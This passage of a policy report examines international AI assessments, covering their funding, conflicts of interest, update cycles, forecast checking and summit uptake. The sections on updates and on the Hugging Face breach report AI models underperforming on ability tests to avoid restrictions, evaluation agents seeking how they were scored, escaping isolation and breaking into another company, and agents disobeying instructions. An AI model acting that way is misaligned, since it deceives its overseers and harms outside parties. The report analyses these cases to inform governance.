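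Reuters reports that the committee settled on "advanced intelligence technologies" and that the final statement does not mention artificial intelligence. Mohammed Al-Jadaan, the Saudi finance minister who chairs the committee, said all members had agreed to the language. Their agreement was an achievement in a week when nearly half the delegates walked out on Russia's finance minister. The April meeting had also ended with a chair's statement instead of a joint one. The Bretton Woods Project (2026) counts that as the eighth time and blames geopolitical rivalry.

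"Super intelligence" usually means AI that greatly surpasses human abilities, so it would have been a confusing name for the software that banks use today. The committee's compromise phrase avoids that problem but is very broad. *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power*, an Arab News commentary by Abdel-Hameed Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, argues that the phrase could also cover quantum computing and high-frequency trading algorithms. A regulator would need to define it before using it in a rule.

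The committee makes only a modest request for work by the Fund. It looks forward to further IMF analysis of AI and to the Fund's recommendations, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ending wars, establishing lasting peace remain essential conditions for sustainable global growth*. Nawar counts five uses of the new phrase in the statement. One concerns analysis and advice within the Fund's mandate, and another the Fund's own "prudent" use of the technology. The other three present the technology as a source of growth, a source of financial risk and a condition for growth led by the private sector.

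The committee can guide the Fund's work, but it cannot write rules for AI companies, and a request for economic analysis does not extend the Fund's mandate to testing models. Nawar therefore goes too far in reading the statement as a decision to govern AI through regulation.

The next meeting is due in Washington in April 2027. A government that wants more from it should propose a specific study, such as one on banks' exposure to AI companies, and ask for a delivery date. Members may agree on that more easily than on a name.

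## Paying for a review and keeping its authors independent

The economists who study AI for the IMF are its employees. Most of the people who write the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's reports have jobs elsewhere, so somebody has to pay them or persuade them to work for free. Either arrangement can affect what they write, or at least whether readers believe it.

### Who pays

The UK pays for the International AI Safety Report mainly through Mila, which Bengio founded. In August 2024 the UK government gave Mila a £200,000 contract for the first report. The contract for the 2026 edition was worth £720,000, according to *International Resource* (2025), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The number of named writers rose only slightly between the two editions, so a bigger team does not explain the increase. Mila faced no competition for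 either contract.

The second contract required Mila to hire and pay the writers, designers, proofreaders and copy-editors. Even if all the money had gone to the 33 writers, they would have received an average of about £22,000 each for ten months, so most of them presumably had another income. The contract also leaves out part of the cost. The notices give no figure for the secretariat's staff and mention no fee for Bengio.

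DSIT secured this money for one edition only. Its award notice dates the contract from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026, so the contract ended within two months of the report's publication. Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on the same day. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a critical blog post from November, had found no renewal.

The UN Panel started with less money. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" when the UN was running short of cash. In February 2026 a South African journalist asked António Guterres how a system with no money could support the panel. According to the UN transcript, he answered that he had "no doubt" about finding funds and hoped that member states would pay their dues.

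The donors turned out to be Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund started with money from eBay's founder. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the Panel for naming the donors without stating amounts or conditions, or distinguishing money from help in kind.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
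|---|---|---|
| Payers | UK government | UN bodies that lend staff, three governments and one private fund |
| Published sums | Contracts of £200,000 and £720,000, without the secretariat's costs | None for the donations |
| Authors' pay | Through Mila, for the writers it hired | None |
| How long the money lasts | To 31 March 2026 under the last known contract | No date published with the donors' names |

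A UN official confirmed at a briefing that members would receive no pay, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings. Members therefore do not depend on the UN for income, but their employers in effect pay for the two or three meetings a week that the first report required. A university or a large technology company can usually absorb that cost, but a self-employed researcher in a poor country may have to turn the work down.

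National testing institutes have a simpler arrangement, because the testers in Britain, the United States and Japan work for public bodies. The institutes don't have to look for donors, but ministers control their budgets and priorities.

The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026, according to Kahl. If a company pays into that fund while the institute is testing its models, the institute should disclose the payment next to the test results.

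### How a payer can influence the findings

A government that wants a gentler report can influence it in several ways before its wording is debated, starting with the choice of subject. At Bletchley, governments confined the UK-led review to frontier AI, and DSIT's notice then left its "final scope" to Bengio. Letting a scientist set the scope reduces ministers' influence, but it also gives the scientist's own interests more weight.

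Tucker and colleagues make this complaint about the UN Panel. They argue that its preliminary report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the harms of existing systems in less depth, much as some of the Panel's best-known members do in their own research. They object that the Panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, though they do not doubt the members' integrity. Their complaint about method is justified, but the one about content is weaker, since whole chapters of the report deal with human rights, culture and child safety.

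Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) returned to the subject after the Panel's September brief on the Hugging Face breach. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* argues that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a fault in the model and preferred technical remedies to legal liability. But the brief, as they quote it, traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment, and it discusses civil liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused a loss. The two sides differ mostly in emphasis, though that can still matter a great deal to an official deciding whether to fund safety research or rewrite liability law.

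DSIT hired the writers through Mila because it considered it essential that they were accountable to Bengio, the chair. This protects the writers well from pressure by ministers but poorly from pressure by Bengio, because he founded the institute that pays them. A commissioner could fix this at little expense by having a university with no link to the chair employ the writers.

Access to drafts gives governments another way to influence a review, but they can use it honestly. Pouget and colleagues record that Ireland's representative published a short dissent to the 2024 interim report, expressing concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". Readers could see both the objection and the text that the writers had kept despite it. Private comments deserve more suspicion, because outsiders can't tell which ones the writers accepted.

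The payer's last opportunity to influence the authors comes when funding is up for renewal. If the authors know that the money runs out soon after publication and that the same ministry will decide whether to fund the next edition, the payer need not threaten anyone. Tucker and colleagues say that the gaps in the UN's disclosures are not evidence of capture. They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work. Committing funds for two or three editions at once would also help.

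### Line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control than either AI review does. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Scientists assess the evidence and write the underlying report, and government representatives then go through the summary line by line.

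Approving the text makes governments more likely to accept it, because they will find it awkward to dismiss a sentence they have approved. Pouget and colleagues credit the procedure with bringing the findings directly into national and international policy. They also value the negotiation itself, because the officials who take part go on to work on domestic policy and in other international talks.

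The climate panel's process is very slow, however, taking five to seven years. A review begun on that timetable at Bletchley in November 2023 would appear between November 2028 and November 2030, whereas Bengio's team published three reports in the first 27 months. Participating states also need expertise and money to take part in approval, so a country with one overworked official has less say than its formal vote suggests.

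The loss of candour is harder to measure. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about the effects of climate change for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues think political pressure is most dangerous where the science is uncertain, such as in judging how likely a future scenario is. Much of the evidence on advanced AI is similarly uncertain. The UN Panel's remark that safety depends largely on "developer goodwill" probably would not have survived a line-by-line negotiation with the developers' home governments.

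The UN's biodiversity panel, IPBES, takes a lighter approach. Its member states agree on the scope and outline at the start and approve the summary in less detail. A cycle takes about three years, which is still too slow for a field where a test result can be out of date in months.

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to follow the climate model anyway and to leave fast, technical reports on advanced AI to an independent body. UN member states chose otherwise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries asked during the negotiations for a modest channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides readily agreed to keep out the influence of big technology companies.

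Member states also wanted to limit the influence of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and donations. According to the same account, they were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. Guterres took staff from three agencies but made his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, the coordinator. Tucker and colleagues want the secretariat kept firmly separate from the scientific work because the Office has its own policy aims. This separation already partly exists, since the UN University staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel's members on substance.

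The richer countries were right about the text. Governments that want more of a stake in the Panel should help set its questions and publish a formal reply to its findings, neither of which would require negotiating over the scientists' wording.

### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times challenged the UN Panel's independence from the AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed these companies, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

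One such tie appears in the Panel's own funding. BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), an article on a partisan American site, quotes a disclosure by the Guardian that the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. The Omidyar Network Fund, which shares its name, is one of the Panel's four named donors. The disclosure did not give the size of the investment, or show whether the fund itself ever owned the shares or whether anyone in the network still held them in 2026. But the Panel's first report relied on Anthropic's publications for some of its most striking security evidence, so the UN should have explained the connection instead of leaving readers to discover it.

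The Panel's disclosure rules cover this kind of tie poorly because they apply only to candidates and members. A member with a grant from an investor in Anthropic may have to declare it, but a donor with shares in the company has no duty to disclose them.

The procedure for members is respectable. Kahl reports that the UN assessed their declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal (stepping aside from a decision). Under the resolution, some members are expected to have conflicts and the UN is asked to manage them, so acknowledging conflicts does not show that anyone broke the rules or that the remedies worked. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives biographies, and Bengio's lists Mila and LawZero, a non-profit he founded. But a biography is much less informative than a declaration, and Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations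 with the preliminary report.

Readers also can't tell from a tie to a funder which way a finding will lean. An investor in Anthropic might want the Panel to reassure governments, but the Panel instead warned that Anthropic's model Mythos could help attackers. Yet Tucker and colleagues argue that alarming stories about powerful models serve to advertise them. If both frightening and comforting findings can benefit the same investor, readers need to examine the evidence for each finding.

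*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023) had already questioned the independence of the taskforce, the forerunner of the UK's AI Security Institute. It presented an investigation by a group called The Citizens, which argued from the members' backgrounds that the taskforce might make decisions that sidelined public safety. Members' backgrounds are a good reason to examine a body's decisions, but they can't show what it decided.

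### Disclosure in other bodies

Tucker and colleagues compare several models that other scientific bodies offer the UN. The European Medicines Agency puts individual experts' declarations of interest in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The European agency's practice suits the UN Panel best, because the Panel's members write about companies whose share prices could move in response. A standing committee would still be useful, since publishing a conflict does not stop a member from voting on the text it affects.

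The British government has been barely more open than the UN. DSIT assessed possible conflicts of interest before giving Mila the £720,000 contract. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

A second case involves the Alignment Project, whose expert advisory board Bengio joined in July 2025. The programme later awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project he leads. The money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. In answer to a question, the government told the Lords that the board had no role in choosing which projects to fund. That is an important safeguard, but the minister did not answer the part of the question about declared interests and recusals. Kahl also points out that the board might have helped shape the programme's priorities before anyone applied,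 although the first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board.

There is no evidence of wrongdoing in any of this, but it shows how one person's separate appointments can escape scrutiny. Different officials check contracts and grants, and neither group checks advisory board seats. Whoever appoints a chair should ask for a list of the chair's other roles and publish it with a note on how each relates to the review.

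### Experts with industry ties

The simplest remedy would be to exclude everyone with a connection to an AI company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended staffing the expert committee with people without direct ties to industry or government. The European Union (2025) states in the rules for its own panel that experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) went further and asked the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

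The amount of expertise this would remove depends on what counts as a tie. The Council on Foreign Relations found that four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Excluding them would remove a tenth of the Panel. But industry pays for much of the world's AI research, so a ban on anyone who has taken company money, or whose laboratory has, could exclude a large part of the field. The Oxford proposal's ban on government ties might even exclude Bengio, whom British ministers appointed to chair the other review.

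Company employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as how developers train their models and which safety tests they skip when a release is late. Companies may find it easier to mislead a panel without them. Strict rules about industry would also not cover other interests. A researcher whose grants fund work on catastrophic risk has a professional reason to think the risk deserves attention, just as a company's scientist has a reason to think it is under control.

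The International AI Safety Report has the better compromise, because companies reviewed the 2026 draft but did not supply its writers. They could correct mistakes and offer evidence without deciding what went into the report. The UN Panel could do the same by hearing company experts as witnesses and publishing their testimony.

### Tests for any review

A reader can check a review's independence without knowing the authors or taking their word for it.

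1. Find the total cost, who paid each part and when the money runs out. A list of donors without amounts is not enough, because a token gift and half the budget look the same on it.
2. Find out who decides whether there will be another edition. The authors are safest if the money for it was already committed when they wrote this one.
3. Compare the mandate with the table of contents. If a major subject is missing, the authors should say who left it out and why.
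4. Ask who could change the text after the authors had finished. Then look for the comments from governments and companies, together with the authors' answers.
5. Look up the chair's declaration of interests and those of two or three authors. If they are confidential, a committee separate from the authors should have reviewed them and had the power to make someone step aside.
6. Trace an important finding to its source. A careful review says who produced a figure and whether anyone else has confirmed it.
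7. Look for disagreement in the text. If dozens of experts from different fields and countries seem to agree about everything, ask what happened to the people who didn't.
8. Find something that the payer would have preferred not to read. One edition may contain nothing of the kind because its subject never touched the payer's interests, but after three or four editions that explanation wears thin.

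## Keeping a review current and checking whether it was right

A review by a careful, independent team can describe AI accurately in December and still mislead a minister who reads it the following autumn. Whoever commissions a review therefore has to plan for updates and for a later check on which findings held up.

### The evidence dilemma

The two international reviews of 2026 both describe the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues see a danger in acting too early as well as in waiting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more worried about acting too late, because the evidence may arrive too late to use and some mistakes cannot be reversed.

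Governments have more than these two options. They can make a rule that expires, one that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, or one that only collects information.

Rules with an expiry date suit cases where a mistake is easy to undo. If a ministry bars AI agents from approving benefit claims for two years and the worry proves groundless, it has lost some efficiency and can let the rule lapse. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. It therefore makes sense to require less proof to delay such a release than to restrict something a regulator can stop next month.

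A trigger is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event occurs. One example is the safeguards against biological misuse that AI companies added in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted theirs without proof that their models had reached the danger levels in their own safety frameworks. This is a sensible way to act early, since the companies still released the models.

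But developers set these danger levels themselves, and the Panel points out that nobody outside the companies verifies them. The tests behind a trigger can also give misleading results. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment. A government should not base a trigger on one test score alone. It could also count reported incidents, or act when a company refuses to let outsiders repeat a test.

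Reporting duties give governments evidence they lack without restricting anything. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents. This kind of duty is the easiest early measure to defend because the reports are useful whether the fears prove right or wrong, though most arrive after the harm has happened.

Sometimes a government should wait. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad limits on AI's help with hacking would also slow the people who find and repair software flaws.

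### The price of a year's delay

The Panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The growth over any period follows from a simple formula:

growth factor = 2^(m ÷ d)

Here m is the number of months that have passed and d is the doubling time in months. Over a year, a doubling time of seven months gives 2^(12 ÷ 7), or about 3.3, and one of four months gives 2³, or 8.

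For example, the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80 per cent reliability. The table shows how the length of those tasks would grow if the trend continued.

| Time since the evidence cut-off | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
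| 2 months, when the report came out | 37 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 6 months | 54 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 12 months | 1 hour 38 minutes | 4 hours |
| 14 months, if the next edition comes out in February 2027 | 2 hours | 5 hours 39 minutes |

An official who relies on the February edition until its successor appears will by then be planning for systems that handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest ones can if the faster trend holds, or a quarter as long if the slower one does.

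### What the measurements leave out

These doubling times come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. Its researchers time skilled people on software and research tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and estimate how long a task can be before the agents fail too often. The estimate depends heavily on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of 2025 managed tasks of about 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%.

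The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 89 days when measured from 2024 and 131 days when measured from 2023. These imply about 17-fold and 7-fold growth in a year, both far above the 3.3-fold growth of the long-run trend. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* corrected the values for recent models, cutting them by up to 20 per cent.

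By May 2026, just before the Panel published its report, the tasks behind the best-known measure of AI progress were too short to test the strongest models reliably. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks give unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached.

An eightfold increase in task length also doesn't make AI eight times as useful or as dangerous. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, where instructions are incomplete and several people have to coordinate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex work, although the programmers believed it was speeding them up. Adoption can lag far behind ability. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years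 before hospitals use it widely. A commissioner with little money should therefore update a chapter on hospitals less often than a chapter on hacking.

Some test results go out of date even though the model hasn't changed. Outside testers have reportedly gotten some models to show stronger hacking skills than tests before release had found.

### Ways to stay current

The simplest remedy is to set a cut-off date for evidence and print it where readers will see it. This doesn't weaken the review, because the reviewers all know which evidence they are judging, but the report omits anything published after that date. METR published its estimate of an 89-day doubling time on 29 January 2026, too late for the February edition, which gave about seven months.

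A single cut-off date can also hide much older evidence. The February edition's chart of AI agents in use comes from a December 2024 survey. The Panel promises only to use the best evidence available at publication, and its chart of test scores has two titles, one giving an end date of April 2026 and the other May. Dating every important number would help more than giving one date at the front.

In late 2025, Bengio's team tried a second remedy by publishing shorter papers called Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The first update, dated 15 October in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards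 and risk management.

In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the first update a "bridge" to the next full report. It came late, nine months after the January edition. On the Panel's range of doubling times, task lengths would have grown between 2.4 and 4.8 times in those months. The second update was timely for any ministry about to rely on companies' risk management promises. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* notes that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, while it remained uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

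Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that government nominees gave feedback on it, as they do on the full report. Still, a short paper written quickly leaves reviewers less time to find mistakes, and its writers can't weigh each new result against the whole field. Key Updates are safest for replacing old numbers, while expert disagreements about what a result means are better settled in the full review.

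The UN Panel's thematic briefs can respond to a particular event. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach appeared about ten weeks after the attack, which is quick for 40 people with other jobs but far too slow for a government that has to respond to an incident. Briefs are also narrow. The Panel gives one dramatic case its own paper, but leaves harms that build slowly, such as worse advice for people who speak minority languages, until the annual report.

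### Evidence that companies hold

Publishing faster does not help if companies do not share the evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders know especially little about AI systems that developers use only internally. Much of what governments know about criminal use of AI also comes from developers and security firms. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an intrusion. Outsiders could not easily check that figure, and the company had an interest in how readers took it, since they could see it as evidence that its models are powerful and that it watches for misuse.

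Reviewers can easily make such claims seem more authoritative than they are. When the United Nations released the preliminary report, its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, described the realities in it as "independently verified". The review tested no models and took some of its evidence from Anthropic, so that description was too strong.

Ongoing access to company data would be the most effective remedy. The Panel describes one version, in which developers share anonymous summaries of how people use their systems, but there is no common standard for protecting privacy in these summaries. Some checks need deeper access. Researchers can test whether a model is being honest by training a second program on the model's internal activity, but if the model is closed, the company has to give them access to that activity.

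Relying on access to confidential company data creates problems for a review. Readers cannot check findings based on that data, and a reviewer who depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to annoy it. Companies also have real trade secrets to protect. A commissioner can reduce these problems by having a second institution examine the same data and by publishing a list of what each company refused to share. Access is not enough for open-weight models, because even the developer can't see how people use a model once they have downloaded it.

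### The Hugging Face breach

The most important test of the 2026 reports so far came in July. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

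METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. The February edition had warned that models look for loopholes in tests, which it calls reward hacking. OpenAI and Hugging Face had reviewed that edition.

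### Five findings checked

| Finding | Source | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will keep investing in more computing power | January 2025 | Five large companies' yearly capital spending heading for $770 billion in 2026 | Confirmed |
| Even chance of 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 | February 2026 | 88% on a harder mix of problems in 2026 | Overtaken |
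| Nobody has reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world | February 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | Overtaken |
| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | February 2026 | The same breach, which OpenAI contained | Still open |
| Nothing guarantees that AI agents will obey instructions, and some already disobey | July 2026 | The same breach | Confirmed |

Bengio and colleagues wrote that investment in 2025 fitted the trends their January 2025 edition had anticipated. A team's favourable assessment of its own earlier work is weak evidence, but the Panel's figures support this one. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was about $150 billion in 2023. But investment was one of the easier things to predict, because companies announce data centres years ahead.

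FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, about a quarter of them at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and the rest harder. The forecasts in the February edition came from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute and concerned undergraduate-level problems, whereas the Panel's 88 per cent covers the three main tiers. This makes the result more impressive, since models would be expected to do better on the easier problems alone. The exact score is less certain, because Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, announced an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable. Although an early arrival does not refute a forecast of even odds, models reached a level that the experts had placed around 2030 about four years early.

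The February finding on cyberattacks was true when Bengio's team wrote it, as far as anyone outside the companies knew. The team explained that AI agents lost track of long attacks and could not recover from simple errors. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and OpenAI found out afterwards. An official who still quotes the finding is wrong, though the breach doesn't show that criminals can do the same with the models available to them.

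Loss of control is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and OpenAI did regain control. Bengio and colleagues also named three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that allows it. The Panel's September brief concluded that three very similar conditions were present together in the Hugging Face case. The February finding may still be correct under the strict definition, but it is no longer a good reason to feel safe.

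The Panel's warning about disobedient agents was confirmed in less than two weeks. The claim was also cautious, since the Panel could already point to earlier cases.

Some errors can be found without later evidence. According to the executive summary of the February edition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". But according to the chapter on cyberattacks, the organisers of the competition had put those vulnerabilities there. The agent also found some unintended vulnerabilities, but nobody knows what share of those it missed.

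### Critics on both sides

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree deeply about how worried to be. Some consider human extinction through AI plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Those who think the reports exaggerate the danger can point to the gap between test scores and actual harm. One AI model beat 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, yet early studies found that AI gave people little or no measurable help with tasks resembling weapons work. A more recent study did find substantial help. In July the Panel still listed the extent of this danger as a question it could not answer.

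Those who think the reports are too mild can point to the two overtaken findings, which both underestimated how soon AI would reach a given level. They also have some support from the chair, Bengio, who warned in The Standard's account of the preliminary report that science could not guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20 per cent chance that six years' worth of AI progress would happen within two years at some point in the next few years, while generalists with a strong forecasting record gave 8 per cent.

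The five findings support the second group's view on the speed of progress, but this kind of check is biased in that group's favour. A single event can disprove a statement that something has not happened, but no event can disprove a warning that something "could" happen, so an exaggerated warning can remain in edition after edition. Neither the breach nor the absence of a catastrophe in 2026 settles whether the alarmed experts are right about extinction.

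Reviewers can correct this bias by writing findings that could turn out to overstate or understate the risk. "We see a 70 per cent chance that AI agents will attack a bank without human direction before March 2028" can be checked against events, whereas "AI may increase the risk of cyberattacks" is too vague to be wrong. In the next edition, reviewers can grade the forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. This forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the attack happened and 0.49 if it did not. One score is weak evidence, but an average over 30 or 40 forecasts would show whether a team tends to overstate or understate risks.

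The February edition describes what has changed since January 2025 but has no chapter that marks the earlier findings as right or wrong. A commissioner should require one and pay somebody outside the writing team to produce it. That person should choose which findings to check before looking at how they turned out.

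## Taking findings into summits, UN talks and treaties

Governments had assessments of advanced AI to consider at four summits between 2023 and 2026 and at a UN meeting in Geneva, and they have since signed several more texts. They did not have to act on the evidence at any of these meetings. Some older treaties do require governments to respond to scientific findings, so they are a useful comparison for anyone deciding where to send a report.

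### Four summits

| Summit | Assessment available | Governments that stayed out | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A British discussion paper on frontier AI | None of those attending | An international scientific report, and testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Bengio's interim report | China, from the ministers' statement | Safety frameworks from 16 companies |
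| Paris, February 2025 | The first full edition | The United States and the UK | General principles, alongside large investment pledges |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The second edition | None of the major AI powers | Usage data and tests in more languages, from developers |

The British government published its discussion paper a week before the Bletchley summit. Twenty-eight countries and the EU then endorsed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. According to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network*, nearly 30 governments also agreed on a scientific network to monitor the field. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, acknowledged there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise. Commissioning more research was one of the few steps that these divided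 governments could all support. A smaller group, which did not include China, also agreed with leading developers to test new models before release.

Bengio's team had finished its interim report by the Seoul summit, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. Their examples included help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. The ministers wanted proposals for these thresholds by the next summit, but that summit's statement did not set any. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their own limits.

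The Paris summit had better evidence than its two predecessors but made less use of it. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, reports that the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Presentations on companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city because the official programme had no room for them. The final statement commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. A commentary on the trade website eTrade for all described this as the end of the "Bletchley AI safety narrative", but also found that the statement gave more weight to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration.

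The United States and the UK refused to sign the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) for different reasons. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. In The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, a spokesman for the prime minister complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Like the earlier summits' texts, the statement covered only civil uses of AI, so it was unlikely to satisfy Britain on national security.

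CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. The list from the Élysée, the French president's office, has 73 entries because it also includes organizations such as Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po.

The New Delhi declaration regained the support of both countries. More than 80 governments and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, China and the UK, but its initiatives were voluntary. Developers separately promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These promises address gaps in the evidence, which makes them more useful to future reviewers than another general statement of concern would have been.

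Over these four summits the assessments became longer and better sourced, while governments said less about severe risks in their texts. The host's priorities seem to have mattered more than the strength of the evidence. A commissioner who wants a summit to discuss a report should therefore negotiate a place on the agenda, and preferably a paragraph in the draft declaration, before the report is finished.

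### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue partly to hear the UN Panel's report, so the Panel did not have to lobby for a place on the agenda. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the session of 6 and 7 July as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired it. Plenary debates covered AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries, safety and trust, and human rights and oversight.

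*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as an informal space for exchanging practices and reviewing the Panel's evidence. Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva, and the Dialogue produces a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. A government can therefore hear an unwelcome finding without having to argue over its wording, but it can also take no action afterwards. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

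During six months of preparatory consultations, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The two aims overlap, because a country can do little about a model's safety if no one there can test it. But an official presenting safety findings at the UN should still expect the first question to be about staff, computers and money.

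The United States sent a small, working-level delegation. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola of the European Commission argued for a credible, independent scientific baseline. In his opening speech, António Guterres made proposals that were his own rather than the Panel's: a child safety pledge, controls on autonomous weapons, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030.

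Policy specialists who discussed the meeting privately on 23 July were mildly positive, according to Tanner and colleagues. Some thought the Panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the debate abstract and could not see where it would lead. The co-chairs wanted practical implementation and thought new declarations alone would not be enough.

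The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. The General Assembly's resolution requires that session's co-chairs to consult governments on common understandings about priorities for governing AI. These consultations will be the first chance to put the Panel's findings into a text that governments have agreed on. Camelli and de Mooij had wanted the two sessions to produce a full roadmap, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but the first session left nearly all of that work to the second.

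### After the Hugging Face breach

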